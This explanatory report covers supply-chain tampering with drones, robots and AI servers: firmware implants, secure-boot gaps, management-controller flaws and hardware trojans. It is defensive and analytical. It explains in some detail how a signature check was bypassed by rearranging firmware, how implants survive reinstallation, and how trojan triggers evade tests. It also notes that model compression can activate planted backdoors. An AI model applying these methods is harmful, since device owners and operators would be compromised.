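# Supply-chain compromise of AI and autonomous systems: altered firmware, hidden components and remote access in commercial hardware

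## What goes into an autonomous machine and where it can be tampered with

In a supply-chain compromise, someone changes a product's parts, code or update service for their own ends and without the buyer's knowledge, either before or after delivery. The products discussed here are autonomous systems, machines such as drones, legged robots and uncrewed boats that sense, decide and act for some time without a person directing each step. The servers that train and run AI models also contain many of the same kinds of chip and raise many of the same questions.

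Hardly any firm or armed force builds such a machine alone. The US Defense Department builds very few of its computer systems from the ground up and often uses commercial parts even in those made specially for government, according to its website DENIX. The site also lists infecting hardware, firmware or software before delivery among the methods that adversaries have already demonstrated. Britain had a small example in August 2026, when its defence ministry confirmed that cameras on Royal Navy drone boats had sent "heartbeat" signals, short messages showing that a device is switched on, to an address in China. The boats' British builder had bought the cameras from another firm, which had vouched for their security, according to Business Standard's *UK Navy finds Chinese parts in unmanned vessels, officials deny data breach*.

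### The layers of one robot

The Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, is a convenient example because researchers have already taken it apart. Its maker, Unitree of Hangzhou, sold 33,294 quadrupeds of all models from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, traced the Go2's design from its sensors to its cloud service.

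The robot's sensors are a camera, microphones, an obstacle radar, a lidar (which measures distance by laser) and a motion sensor that registers tilt and acceleration. A main computer built around a processor from the Chinese chip firm Rockchip selects the robot's actions and sends commands to a low-level motor controller, which drives the legs. For heavier AI work, an internal network switch connects a second computer, Nvidia's Orin NX, which contains an accelerator (a chip that runs the arithmetic of AI models quickly). Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 4G radios link the robot to outside devices and networks, and a battery-management circuit controls charging and power. Outside the robot's body, a phone app sets it up and steers it, and a cloud service records who owns it.

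Many of these parts also hold firmware, the low-level code that starts a device and runs its components beneath the operating system. A robot's software is therefore a collection of programs from several firms, and the owner sees only a few of them.

Unitree makes more of its own parts than most brands would. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* lists motors, reducers (the gearboxes in the joints) and encoders (which measure joint position) among the parts it manufactures itself. Unitree also develops its own lidar and power-management modules, but outside contractors mount the chips onto its circuit boards.

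Some of Unitree's electronics appear to come from American and European companies. Kharon, a firm that researches companies' business ties, compared the suppliers named in Unitree's share prospectus with those suppliers' own catalogues. One supplier of "international-brand" modules lists only Nvidia's Jetson computers under that description, another distributes Intel's RealSense cameras, and a third sources power-switching chips from American and European makers. Kharon inferred these links from catalogues, though the Orin NX in the Go2 is a Jetson module, which supports the first link. Unitree says imported materials make up roughly 20 percent of its purchases. An analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, told Kharon that this figure understates Unitree's reliance on foreign suppliers, because some purchases counted as domestic depend on parts and production machinery from Japan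 and Germany.

An autonomous machine's circuit boards can combine parts from several suppliers. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of Unitree's G1 humanoid, whose main board held a Rockchip processor, FORESEE flash storage, SK hynix memory and a separate Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module. The robot's software included a release of ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework, that had been unsupported since May 2023. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) treats the G1's weaknesses as relevant to the Go2 because the two share a firmware architecture, a Bluetooth set-up process and a cloud back end. This overlap is a good reason to check each machine for the other's faults, but it does not prove that they are present.

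A small drone has much the same parts, with a flight controller in place of the leg controller. FCC (2026), a fact sheet from the US communications regulator, lists a drone's critical components as data transmission devices, communications systems, flight controllers, ground control stations, navigation systems, sensors and cameras, batteries with their management systems, and motors, together with the software for each. A teardown in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) shows an ordinary router from another company, Mikrotik, inside the MiR100, a wheeled factory robot. The robot's main computer and the safety controller that is supposed to stop the robot both plug into that router, so a third-party device sits between them.

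### From chip design to repair

People handle each part before it goes into the robot, and others handle the robot after it reaches the buyer. People at different stages can change different things and affect different numbers of machines.

| Stage | Who handles the product | What they could alter | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Chip firm, sellers of ready-made circuit blocks | The circuit itself | Every chip of that design |
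| Fabrication | Contract chip factory, packaging plant | The pattern printed on the silicon, or the finished chip | A production run or more |
| Board assembly | Board contractor, parts distributor | Which chips go on the board; extra parts | A batch |
| Firmware loading | Brand, module makers, authors of shared code | Start-up code, control software, AI model | A batch or a whole product line |
| Distribution | Shippers, importers, resellers | Parts or firmware in opened boxes | Chosen units |
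| Updates | Whoever controls the update servers and signing keys | Most code on a connected machine | One unit or all of them |
| Repair | Service centre, anyone with the machine on a bench | Parts and firmware | One unit |

Tampering early in the supply chain affects many devices but is hard to target. Someone who alters a chip design cannot easily know whether a given chip will end up in a patrol robot or a television box. A reseller or repairer has access to few machines but often has a good idea of who owns them.

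Someone with physical access to a machine late in the supply chain needs little skill to tamper with it if it lacks built-in protections. Huang and colleagues found that anyone who could connect to the Go2's main board could copy its firmware and write altered firmware back without a password. The robot had no secure boot, a start-up process in which each piece of code checks the signature of the next, to prevent this. They add that the legitimate owner then cannot verify what the robot is running. Mayoral-Vilches counts the G1's many plug-in connectors, which make maintenance easy, as possible places to insert a malicious part.

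Software also has suppliers, and they are harder to list than chip makers. CNA, a US non-profit research organisation, has built a tool that lists the software components in drones. *Inside the Drone Software Supply Chain*, by CNA's Benjamin Sugg, reports that the tool found the same vulnerable package in development kits for two unrelated flight controllers. A buyer who chose both brands to spread the risk would not have avoided the flaw.

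AI software adds suppliers that a conventional machine does not have. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to a public code library under the name of a genuine component of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models. Some developers' installation tools downloaded the fake package, which collected user names and files and sent them out. Smith and Ingram (2025) describe the case in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. Engineers can also introduce a risk when they compress a large model or store its numbers at lower precision to fit it onto a small computer such as a Jetson, a step that most robots need. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which this conversion triggered malicious behaviour planted in the model, so a developer who tests only the full-size version could miss it.

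Updates can keep changing a machine's software throughout its life. On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches observed the update service holding a live connection to an external server. Makers use such a connection to repair flaws in machines they have already sold, and without one the flaws would remain. But because the code can change later, an inspection on the day of delivery covers only the code present that day.

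### Four things an attacker may want

An attacker may want to read data, take control of the machine, make it less reliable or stop it. Public discussion tends to focus on the first two. *UAS Cybersecurity*, a page of drone guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that weak software and firmware can lead to stolen data or unauthorised control. The national security determination quoted in the FCC's December 2025 notice lists "destructive operations" as well as surveillance and data theft.

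To steal data, an attacker needs access to a sensor or stored records, and a way to send the data out. The data can come from the camera, microphones, lidar maps or position logs, and leave through the radio, phone app, docking station or cloud service. A compromised battery controller would be poorly suited to this because it holds little data and usually has no radio.

To control the machine, an attacker needs access to some point on the path that commands follow. The main computer and the motor or flight controller are the obvious points, but access to the phone is sometimes enough. Huang and colleagues found that the Go2's app passed on motion commands from any other app on the same phone without checking their source. The cloud service offers another route, because the robot accepts whoever the service records as its owner. The same team found that an outsider could claim an unregistered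 robot or cancel a legitimate owner's registration.

Making a system less reliable is the least familiar aim and perhaps the one best suited to hidden hardware. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers who reach an AI system no longer need to pursue the traditional goals of gaining wider access and stealing files. They can slow the system down, flood it with false alarms or make it less accurate. They could do this through the sensors, the accelerator, the AI model, the power supply or the motor controller. If a guard robot reports intruders who are not there, its operators will soon stop paying attention to it, and they will probably blame the software or the weather.

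An attacker who wants to stop the machine can target anything it needs to run: the battery controller, the motor controller, the start-up firmware or, if the robot depends on one, the cloud account.

Data theft and live remote control require at least an occasional connection to the outside, which produces traffic that someone can look for. Faults and shutdowns can be caused without a connection, because a hidden function can stay inactive until a certain condition (the trigger) is met, then carry out the harmful act (the payload) without sending or receiving any messages. Disconnecting a robot from the internet therefore protects much better against spying than against sabotage.

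### Vulnerability, service channel, backdoor or dependence

News reports and official statements often run together four situations that call for different evidence and different remedies.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone in, whether or not anyone intended it to. Much of what Huang and colleagues found on the Go2 meets this definition, including an encryption key shared by every robot and every copy of the app, and a trivial default password that the owner never had to change. MAVLink, a common language for messages between drones and ground stations, is an even clearer example. Sugg notes that its first version had no way to check who had sent a command. The designers published it openly and many vendors adopted it, so a secret purpose is very unlikely.

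An undisclosed service channel is a connection that the maker built for its own use and did not tell the owner about. Mayoral-Vilches recorded the G1 sending data on its condition and surroundings to outside servers without notice or consent. He calls the robot a Trojan horse, but the intent this implies is his interpretation, not something he measured. Manufacturers also collect operating data for ordinary reasons, such as diagnosing faults.

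A backdoor is a deliberate and undisclosed way into a device that bypasses its normal access checks. Examining the hardware can rarely show whether a way in was deliberate. Unitree's G1 robot is an example. Mayoral-Vilches judged its security architecture, which uses new credentials at every start, probably the most elaborate he had seen in a commercial robot. He was then able to break one of its encryption layers because all G1s shared a key. A careful firm could have shared the key by mistake or to leave itself an opening.

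Dependence on a foreign supplier is a risk even if no machine has been altered, because the supplier may stop selling, stop issuing updates or come under an export ban. The risk runs in both directions. American agencies worry about Chinese robots, while Kharon reports that Unitree warns investors in its prospectus that export controls may cut it off from imported parts. The FCC lists harm to the US drone industry from reliance on foreign devices separately from surveillance or attack, but its rule covers both concerns by looking at where a drone was produced. Place of production is fair evidence of dependence and of which government could pressure the maker, but very weak evidence that anyone has altered a particular machine.

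Better evidence comes from examining the function itself. An examiner can check whether the maker listed it in a manual or settings menu, whether it requires proof of identity, and who controls the server, account or key at the other end. The examiner can also check whether the function has an ordinary use, such as delivering updates, that would explain why an engineer included it.

A function that accepts commands from anyone looks more like carelessness than design, since a spy would normally want exclusive access. The case for a backdoor is strongest where a function is hidden, accepts only a secret key held by an outsider, and does nothing the product needs. It is weakest for a documented update service under the maker's own key. None of these signs is conclusive. A competent attacker might disguise a backdoor as a clumsy default password because investigators will dismiss it as a mistake,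 and an honest update service becomes an attacker's tool if someone steals the signing key or a government orders its use. Proof of intent usually has to come from outside the device, from internal documents, witnesses or a record of someone using the backdoor.

These cases need different remedies. A patch fixes a vulnerability, while an undisclosed service channel needs to be disclosed and given a working off switch. A proven backdoor makes everything else from the same source suspect, and only a second supplier can end dependence on the first. The first three may be interchangeable to an attacker, because a flaw that only the attacker knows about gives access to the machine just as well as a deliberately built backdoor.

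For someone about to deploy a machine, then, the motive for a change matters less than whether the buyer can find the change and what it can do if nobody finds it. The harm a change can do doesn't necessarily depend on how easy it is to find. Anyone who monitors a camera's network traffic can spot a regular heartbeat signal, which may do no damage by itself. An altered circuit in a motor controller might pass every test the buyer can afford and still stop the machine.

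## Altered firmware

An attacker can alter firmware without the chip factory or soldering bench needed to alter a circuit. It takes only a file and a way to write it into the device's memory, and the same file can go into every unit of a model. Most of the detailed cases involve routers, hospital equipment and servers, because researchers have published more about their firmware than about the firmware of drones and robots. All these devices start up in much the same way.

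### How a device starts

A processor that has just received power can run only the code at one fixed location. The rest loads in stages:

1. The boot ROM is a small program that the chip maker fixes in the silicon and nobody can rewrite. It reads the next piece of code from a flash memory chip.
2. The bootloader sits in that flash memory, where an update can replace it. It sets up the main hardware, then finds the operating system and loads it.
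3. The kernel, the core of the operating system, takes over the hardware and starts a list of background programs.
4. Those programs do the device's visible work, such as routing traffic or walking a robot across a room.

An attacker can tamper with any boot stage after the first. Changing an early stage gives control over everything that loads later, but adding a program to the kernel's list takes less skill and is often enough.

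Secure boot adds a check at each link. The maker runs the code through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number that is different if even one character changes. The maker signs that number with a private key, which it keeps secret. The device holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not produce them. Before running each piece of code, the device computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. Nothing runs before the boot ROM to check it, so the whole chain depends on that program and on the first public key, which chip makers usually burn permanently into the chip.

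A valid signature is evidence that someone with the private key approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show what the code does.

### Where the chain breaks

Some devices, such as Unitree's Go2 robot dog, have no check at all and run whatever code is in their flash memory.

In other devices, the checks cover only part of the startup process. In *Broken Trust* (2025), Anton Ivanov of the firmware security firm Binarly examined a Supermicro server board with a "root of trust", a protected starting point on which later checks depend. He found that the board's management controller, a small computer that looks after the server, checked only its bootloader at startup and then ran a kernel he had altered. A buyer who sees "secure boot" on a data sheet therefore needs to ask which software it checks.

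If a signing key leaks, anyone with a copy can produce firmware that every device of that model accepts as genuine. The maker then has to update every device, wherever it is, to accept a new public key and reject the old one. On the same Supermicro board, Ivanov found that the start-up process used test keys to check parts of the firmware. Test keys are meant for development, and developers rarely guard them as carefully as production keys. Supermicro responded that additional code checks the firmware with production keys.

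Microsoft set the 2011 certificates behind its Secure Boot system to expire in June 2026, and Supermicro warned that devices relying only on them would stop receiving security updates for their start-up software. Old firmware is also a risk, because a version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Ivanov reinstalled an older version on the board, so an attacker could have restored flaws the maker had already fixed.

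The code that checks firmware can be wrong. Ivanov explains that before a Supermicro controller installs new firmware, it takes the public key from the firmware already running and the signature from the new file. It then reads a table in the new file that lists which parts the signature covers, computes one hash over all of them, and checks that hash against the signature.

The table was the weak point because it came from the file being checked. An attacker could move the genuine code to an unused part of the file, change the table to point there, and put other code where the controller starts running. The hash still matched because all the genuine code was present, so the controller installed the file.

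Nvidia's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro issued a patch in January 2025. Binarly bypassed that patch and disclosed two more flaws in September. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) recounts that Binarly then bypassed the next patches too, and that Supermicro released a third round in January 2026. Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that it fixes the vulnerability. He also noticed that Supermicro had kept the same signing keys, and that on one board the new checks run in a less protected part of the controller's software, where an attacker who already has full control of the controller could bypass them.

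Secure boot does not protect against malicious code signed by the manufacturer, because code signed with the manufacturer's key passes every check. The result is the same if a government orders the manufacturer to add the code, or if an intruder inserts it into the manufacturer's files before signing. Attestation, in which another machine checks what firmware a device is running, would not expose the code either, because the device is running the official version. Secure boot can also leave the owner worse off, since a device that accepts only its manufacturer's signature will reject replacement firmware from someone the owner trusts more.

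Secure boot protects a product against people who handle it after the maker does, such as resellers, repairers and thieves. It does very little for a buyer who distrusts the maker.

### Why reinstalling does not remove an implant

Reinstalling an operating system rewrites the disk or the part of flash memory that holds it. Firmware is usually stored elsewhere, often on its own chip, so reinstallation doesn't change it. When the server restarts, the altered firmware loads first and can interfere with the clean operating system.

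In 2019, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated that malicious firmware on cloud servers rented as whole physical machines could remain after one customer left and affect the next. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the firmware was in a server's management controller, and wiping the disks between customers did not remove it.

Altered firmware can also block its own removal. On the Supermicro boards, the running firmware supplies the key used to check its replacement, so a malicious version could reject a clean file or falsely report that it had been replaced. The owner would then have to write to the chip directly with outside equipment or replace the board. A factory reset does not remove an implant added at the factory, because the reset restores the manufacturer's copy of the firmware.

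### How updates can reach a whole fleet

A connected device regularly checks its maker's server for newer firmware. If there is any, the device downloads the file, verifies the signature (some devices skip this step) and installs it. Someone who controls both the server and the signing key can change the firmware on every connected unit of a model without physical access to any of them.

Makers commonly send a new firmware version to a small group of devices first, in case it causes trouble. The same system could send a malicious version to only one customer's machines, and a researcher who downloaded the public version would find nothing wrong with it.

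If a device does not check firmware signatures, an attacker who controls or impersonates the update server can install altered firmware on it. The routers and the patient monitor described next both had this weakness.

### Three implants in ZBT routers

Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT) makes routers that connect through mobile networks, many of which are sold under other companies' names. In August 2026, the security firm VulnCheck published two reports of hidden remote-control programs, which it calls implants, in ZBT firmware.

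VulnCheck named the first implant ENDLESSDOORS. It starts whenever the router does and connects to a server on the internet. Jacob Baines, VulnCheck's chief technology officer, explains in *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* that the implant runs under the name of an ordinary part of Linux, the router's operating system, and uses full administrator rights to carry out any command the server sends. Neither the implant nor the server has to prove its identity, so Baines was able to impersonate the server on an isolated network and take control of a router he had bought. Because the router opens the connection from inside the network, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it.

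Every firmware file on ZBT's download page contained the implant. Baines names 20 models: WG108, WG209, WG259, WG1602, WG1608-DSIM, WG2105, WG2107, WG3526, WE826-T3-DSIM, WE1026-5G-WD, WE1326, WE2007, WE2008-DSIM, WE2416, WE3326, WE5927, WE5931, WE5931AC, Z8102AX-2DSIM and CPE2801. VulnCheck classes the problem as embedded malicious code and rates it 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

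VulnCheck then bought an $88 router on Amazon from a small New York company that sells it under the name Deep Orange. The router was a relabelled ZBT model with firmware from 2019, too old to contain ENDLESSDOORS. In *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*, Baines describes two other implants that the team found in the router.

DARKLANTERN waits to be contacted from the internet, and the router's default firewall settings allow this. Its only protections are a key that is the same in every copy and a check of the device's identity that has a built-in exception. Between 18 and 21 August, VulnCheck's scan found 203 exposed devices in 22 countries, which identified themselves as 16 different models. The device count is a minimum, since the scan could not detect routers behind another firewall. Baines thinks the number was once much larger, because these are old models.

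SPEAKINGSTONE makes outgoing connections, as ENDLESSDOORS does, but has more functions. Its operator can run commands, copy the owner's internet account password, redirect the owner's web traffic to other servers and open a tunnel into the router. The firmware also contained an unregistered domain as a backup server address. VulnCheck registered the domain, and 392 devices had connected to it by 21 August. The devices had no way to verify who controlled the server.

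Of those devices, 390 were in China and 363 were the same model, which the carrier China Mobile had apparently supplied to its customers. Baines concludes that SPEAKINGSTONE is domestic Chinese surveillance technology. He may be right, but carriers everywhere manage their customers' routers remotely, and a badly built management system could also explain a large fleet of one model on one network. Baines counters that such systems do not steal passwords or redirect traffic. The count is also weak evidence about routers outside China, because a device uses the backup address only if it has no main one. The Deep Orange router's main address belonged to ZBT.

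Owners may have trouble finding out whether they have a ZBT router because the hardware is sold under other brands. Baines traced it to Lippert and Wave WiFi in the United States, OneX in Australia, MOFI in Canada, and Digineo and ALLNET in Germany. Some other brands have closer ties to ZBT, which owns the WiFlyer trademark. ZBT may also have a supplier of its own, since a key inside DARKLANTERN appears to refer to MoreQuick, the Chinese firm that Baines says developed the Deep Orange router's firmware.

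Not every relabelled router has an implant. MOFI writes its own firmware, and VulnCheck found no implant in the version it examined. A buyer who checked only who built the circuit board would have wrongly concluded that the router had one.

ZBT called ENDLESSDOORS an "after-sales technical support tool" for use only when a customer asks for help, and said that nobody had used it for unauthorised access. Baines found no way for a customer to give or refuse permission. He added that ZBT cannot know who has used the implants, because anyone able to intercept the connection could use them. According to TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors*, ZBT denied malicious intent but withdrew the firmware and promised patches. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reported no public evidence that anyone had used the feature against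 customers.

ZBT's explanation that ENDLESSDOORS is a support tool means that the company installed it on purpose. The program was also disguised and undisclosed, so it is a backdoor even if ZBT's account of its purpose is true. Only the purpose remains in dispute. The lack of any identity check is slight evidence against espionage, but a spy could have been careless.

VulnCheck did not warn ZBT before publishing. Baines argues that advance notice is meant to give a maker time to fix a mistake, and that here it would only have alerted whoever runs the servers. As a result, owners and potential attackers learned of the problem at the same time, when no repaired firmware was available. He advises replacing the routers, or at least isolating them and strictly limiting what they can connect to. Someone with the right access can switch the implant off, but would still have to trust the rest of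 the firmware.

### The Contec patient monitor

Opinion about intent was more evenly divided over the Contec CMS8000, a monitor that displays a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) examined three versions of its firmware after an outside researcher reported a flaw. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a function that connects to a fixed internet address, copies any files it finds there and writes them over the monitor's own. The address belonged to a university with no evident link to the maker. Using an invented patient on a simulated network, CISA confirmed that the monitor also sent patient data to that address when it started.

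CISA judged that the function was very unlikely to be an update feature, because it did not check the files, track versions or record what it had replaced, as a normal updater does. Contec sent CISA two trial patches, and the function was still in the later one. That patch left the monitor's network connection off at start-up, but the function turned it back on.

Researchers at the security firm Claroty bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and concluded instead that the engineers had mistakenly chosen a public internet address rather than one reserved for private networks. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* reports that Contec's manuals print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer, inside the hospital network. Firms that resell the monitor under other names repeat the instruction. The researchers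 could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor as it booted.

Claroty still considered the design dangerous. If a hospital had not set up its own computer at that address, its monitors would try to contact the computer at that address on the internet, and whoever controlled that computer could send them malicious files. In 2022, the researchers had impersonated the address to take over a monitor, display false vital signs and lock it as ransomware would.

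CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, the February 2025 revision of its advisory, states that the function runs when someone tries to update the device from its menu, and credits Claroty with reporting a second function that runs on a button press. Both facts make the update explanation more likely than CISA first thought, although the agency kept the word "backdoor". Together with the printed address, they make insecure design the better explanation. They do not excuse that design or show whether anyone at the other end ever exploited it.

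Whether or not the hidden function was deliberate, CISA rated it less severe (7.5) than an ordinary programming flaw in the same monitor (9.8), because an attacker could exploit the programming flaw over the network without anyone touching the device. The agency knew of no attacks using either, but warned that an attacker could attack every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once.

The FDA, the US medical-device regulator, reports in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) that Contec's eventual remedy was a July 2025 patch that removes networking altogether, so staff can read the monitor only at the bedside. The FDA knew of no injuries or deaths. In May 2026, US senator Tom Cotton (2026) cited the case in a letter asking the FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made medical devices cleared before 29 March 2023.

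### The controller inside an AI server

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor, firmware and network connection, and it keeps running on standby power when the server is off. Technicians use it to repair servers remotely. The controller can turn the server on and off, open a remote console, load an operating system and rewrite firmware (Help Net Security, *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, 2026). Security software on the server runs in a layer above the controller and cannot monitor its activity.

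In AI data centres these controllers also monitor the temperature and power use of the accelerators, according to Eclypsium. The firm says an attacker could use them to install hidden software, alter the start-up firmware, keep a server rebooting or damage it permanently with excess voltage. Training a large AI model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so even the reboots would be expensive. Eclypsium sells firmware security products and has an interest in emphasising the danger, but the attacks it describes follow from what the controllers are designed to do.

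The most serious of the recently disclosed flaws was in MegaRAC, controller software from the American firm AMI. It let an attacker skip the login by making a request appear to come from the server itself. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the disclosure date as 11 March 2025 and the severity as 10.0, the maximum. On 25 June, the flaw became the first in a management controller to join CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to fix it or stop using the product. CISA's listing is evidence of real attacks but doesn't show their scale, and Eclypsium names no attacker or victim.

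| Flaw | Disclosed | What the attacker needs first | Severity | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC login bypass (CVE-2024-54085) | March 2025 | A network connection to the controller | 10.0 | Yes |
| Supermicro signature-check flaws (CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198) | September 2025 | Administrator access to the controller | 6.6 and 6.4 | None reported at disclosure |
| Supermicro email-service flaw (CVE-2026-3820) | June 2026 | Administrator access to the controller | 7.2 | None reported at disclosure |

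The scores for the signature-check flaws come from The Hacker News (2025). Supermicro had found no evidence of attacks using them, according to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*. CISA's assessment of CVE-2025-7937, in the public database GCVE (2025), also recorded no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact "total". The email-service flaw lets an administrator's settings run unintended commands on the controller. Its score comes from Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-3820* (2026). GCVE (2026) lists permanent compromise of the controller among the possible results and records no known exploitation.

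The signature-check flaws have medium scores partly because the attacker must already be an administrator of the controller. But an attacker with that access can install firmware that survives every reinstallation of the server. A dishonest technician, a previous tenant or an outsider with a stolen password might have that access.

Many operators make the password easier to steal by leaving management controllers exposed to the public internet. Help Net Security reported that researchers at Lava found 36,872 such controllers in July 2026. About two thirds of them, 24,650, would send a password hash to anyone before login. An attacker can then test guesses against the hash offline, without making more login attempts that the operator might notice. The weakness is part of a login protocol from 2004, but operators can keep outsiders from exploiting it by taking the controllers off the public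 internet.

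## Hidden parts in chips and on circuit boards

A change that a factory etches into silicon stays for the life of the chip, beneath every program the chip runs. An investigator can copy firmware out of a device and compare it with the maker's file, and an owner can sometimes replace it, but neither is possible with a circuit.

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. Like other hidden functions, it has a trigger and a payload. A well-made trigger fires so rarely that the chip behaves normally in tests and everyday use. The payload might leak a key, give an intruder administrator rights, corrupt the arithmetic behind an AI model's decisions or stop the chip altogether.

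*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) divides triggers into combinational and sequential. A combinational trigger fires when certain signals inside the chip take particular values at the same moment. A sequential trigger needs a series of events over many ticks of the chip's clock, so it must include a counter or some other memory. A chip built to fail after two years of running would have a sequential trigger.

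An attacker has to hide the added circuitry both from testers and from anyone who inspects the chip, and the two aims conflict. As Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) explain in *A2*, a more elaborate trigger is less likely to fire during a test, but it usually takes more circuitry, which an inspector is more likely to notice.

### Where a trojan can get in

Chip firms rarely draw every transistor themselves. Engineers describe what the chip should do in a specialised programming language and buy ready-made blocks for common jobs. Software tools then translate the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Each gate comes from a standard-cell library, a catalogue of small circuits that someone else has drawn. The firm sends the finished layout as a file to a foundry, the factory that makes the chips.

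Someone who sells a design block can put a trojan in it, and every chip that includes the block will contain the trojan too. A corrupted design tool could add one while translating the engineers' description of the chip into a circuit, without changing the description. The supplier of the cell library, often the foundry, can alter the cells.

Altering a chip is hardest at the foundry. Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker there receives only the shapes to print, without the names that would reveal what each part does, and cannot enlarge the chip or move existing parts. But Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, argue that a single employee with access to the layout files could swap a few cells, as could an outsider who intercepted the files on their way to the foundry. The production line would then print the altered design as if it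 were the real one.

### Trojans that researchers have built

In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues built small circuits that would support whatever software an attacker chose to run. Earlier researchers had designed trojans for a single task, such as leaking the key from an encryption circuit. King's team altered the design of Leon3, an open-source processor, and loaded it onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The resulting computer ran Linux.

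When one of their circuits detected a preset sequence of bytes, it disabled the barrier that keeps ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory. Any program that used the sequence could then give itself administrator privileges. The circuit added 959 gates, or 0.05 percent, to a processor of about 1.8 million gates.

A larger circuit of 1,341 gates, or 0.08 percent, let the processor run hidden firmware that the operating system could not see. The attacker sent the computer an unrequested network message. The operating system inspected the message and discarded it, but the inspection caused the trojan to load the code inside. A password chosen by the attacker then opened any account. The hidden code removed itself after the login, so the break-in slowed the computer by only 1.34 percent, compared with 1.32 percent for the same theft by someone with the genuine password. Leaving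 the code running continuously slowed the computer by 13 percent, which an attentive operator might notice.

King's team worked from the processor's source code, as a dishonest designer would, whereas a foundry has to start from the finished layout. In 2013, Becker and colleagues proposed a trojan that a foundry could insert without adding gates or wires, by altering only the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how each transistor conducts.

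The main example in the 2013 paper "Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" is a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Programs use such generators to make encryption keys, and a good one produces 128 unpredictable bits at a time. Changing the dopants in four of the 32 transistors in a storage cell fixes that cell's output at 0 or 1. By fixing most of the cells that feed the generator, an attacker could leave only 32 unpredictable bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try. The output would still look random to anyone else because the generator scrambles it, and it passed the standard US tests of randomness. The altered design could also pass the generator's self-test, since the attacker could choose fixed values that produced the expected checksum. This was a design exercise and is not evidence about the chips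 Intel sold.

The dopant trojan is always on. Yang and colleagues note that it can only alter existing circuits, which makes a sophisticated trigger hard to build and makes testing more likely to expose the trojan. It is also easier to see than its inventors believed. For *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) made a chip on the same principle and could tell the dopants apart under an electron microscope, though the inspection could take up to 16 times as many images as usual.

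Yang's team designed A2, a tiny trojan that an attacker at a foundry could add to a chip and later trigger with software. Each time a chosen wire in the processor switches, a little charge flows into a capacitor, and between switches the charge leaks away. Ordinary software switches that wire too rarely to fill the capacitor. The attacker's program switches it repeatedly until the voltage passes a threshold, and the trojan then flips the bit that records whether a program has administrator rights. An equivalent digital counter needed 91 cells, while A2 needed as little as one added gate, placed in the empty space that every chip layout contains.

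The team had the processor manufactured with A2 inside it, taking up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs triggered it. Because charge leaks faster when the chip is warm, an attacker could make temperature part of the trigger, so a drone with such a chip might pass every test in a warm lab but fail when flown in cold weather.

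A2 is the strongest of these demonstrations because it was built in silicon, but the team attacked a processor whose design it knew completely. The team expected that someone at a foundry could work out which wire and bit to attack from the layout alone, though it acknowledged that this would be harder.

### Trojans inside the standard parts

More recent work has shifted from adding circuits to tampering with or replacing existing ones. Dorschel and colleagues studied electron-microscope images of four chips with feature sizes from 90 to 28 nanometres. In every chip's cell library, they found cells that perform different logic but look identical or nearly identical in the images. Most were pairs whose outputs are opposite. The 28-nanometre library had markedly more lookalike cells than the others.

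The team used such pairs of lookalike cells to design a backdoor in Ibex, an open-source processor core, that gives administrator rights to an ordinary program. An inspector comparing images of the chip with its layout would see nothing wrong. The finding applies to one kind of image, and a more expensive technique that shows dopants might distinguish some of the paired cells. A cheap defence is to find the lookalike cells in advance and leave them out of sensitive designs.

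Saravanan and colleagues hid the trojan inside the cells. This leaves the chip designer's netlist unchanged, because it lists the cells without describing their contents. The team tested this on four benchmark designs with 1,990 to 160,756 gates. Twenty infected cells enlarged the largest design by only 0.05 percent, but the smallest by 3.63 percent, which a careful engineer might question.

None of the detection methods tested found the trojans, but several of those methods examine the netlist, which contained no trace of them. The result is a good reason to check the cell library. It doesn't show that every kind of inspection would fail, and the trojans existed only in simulation.

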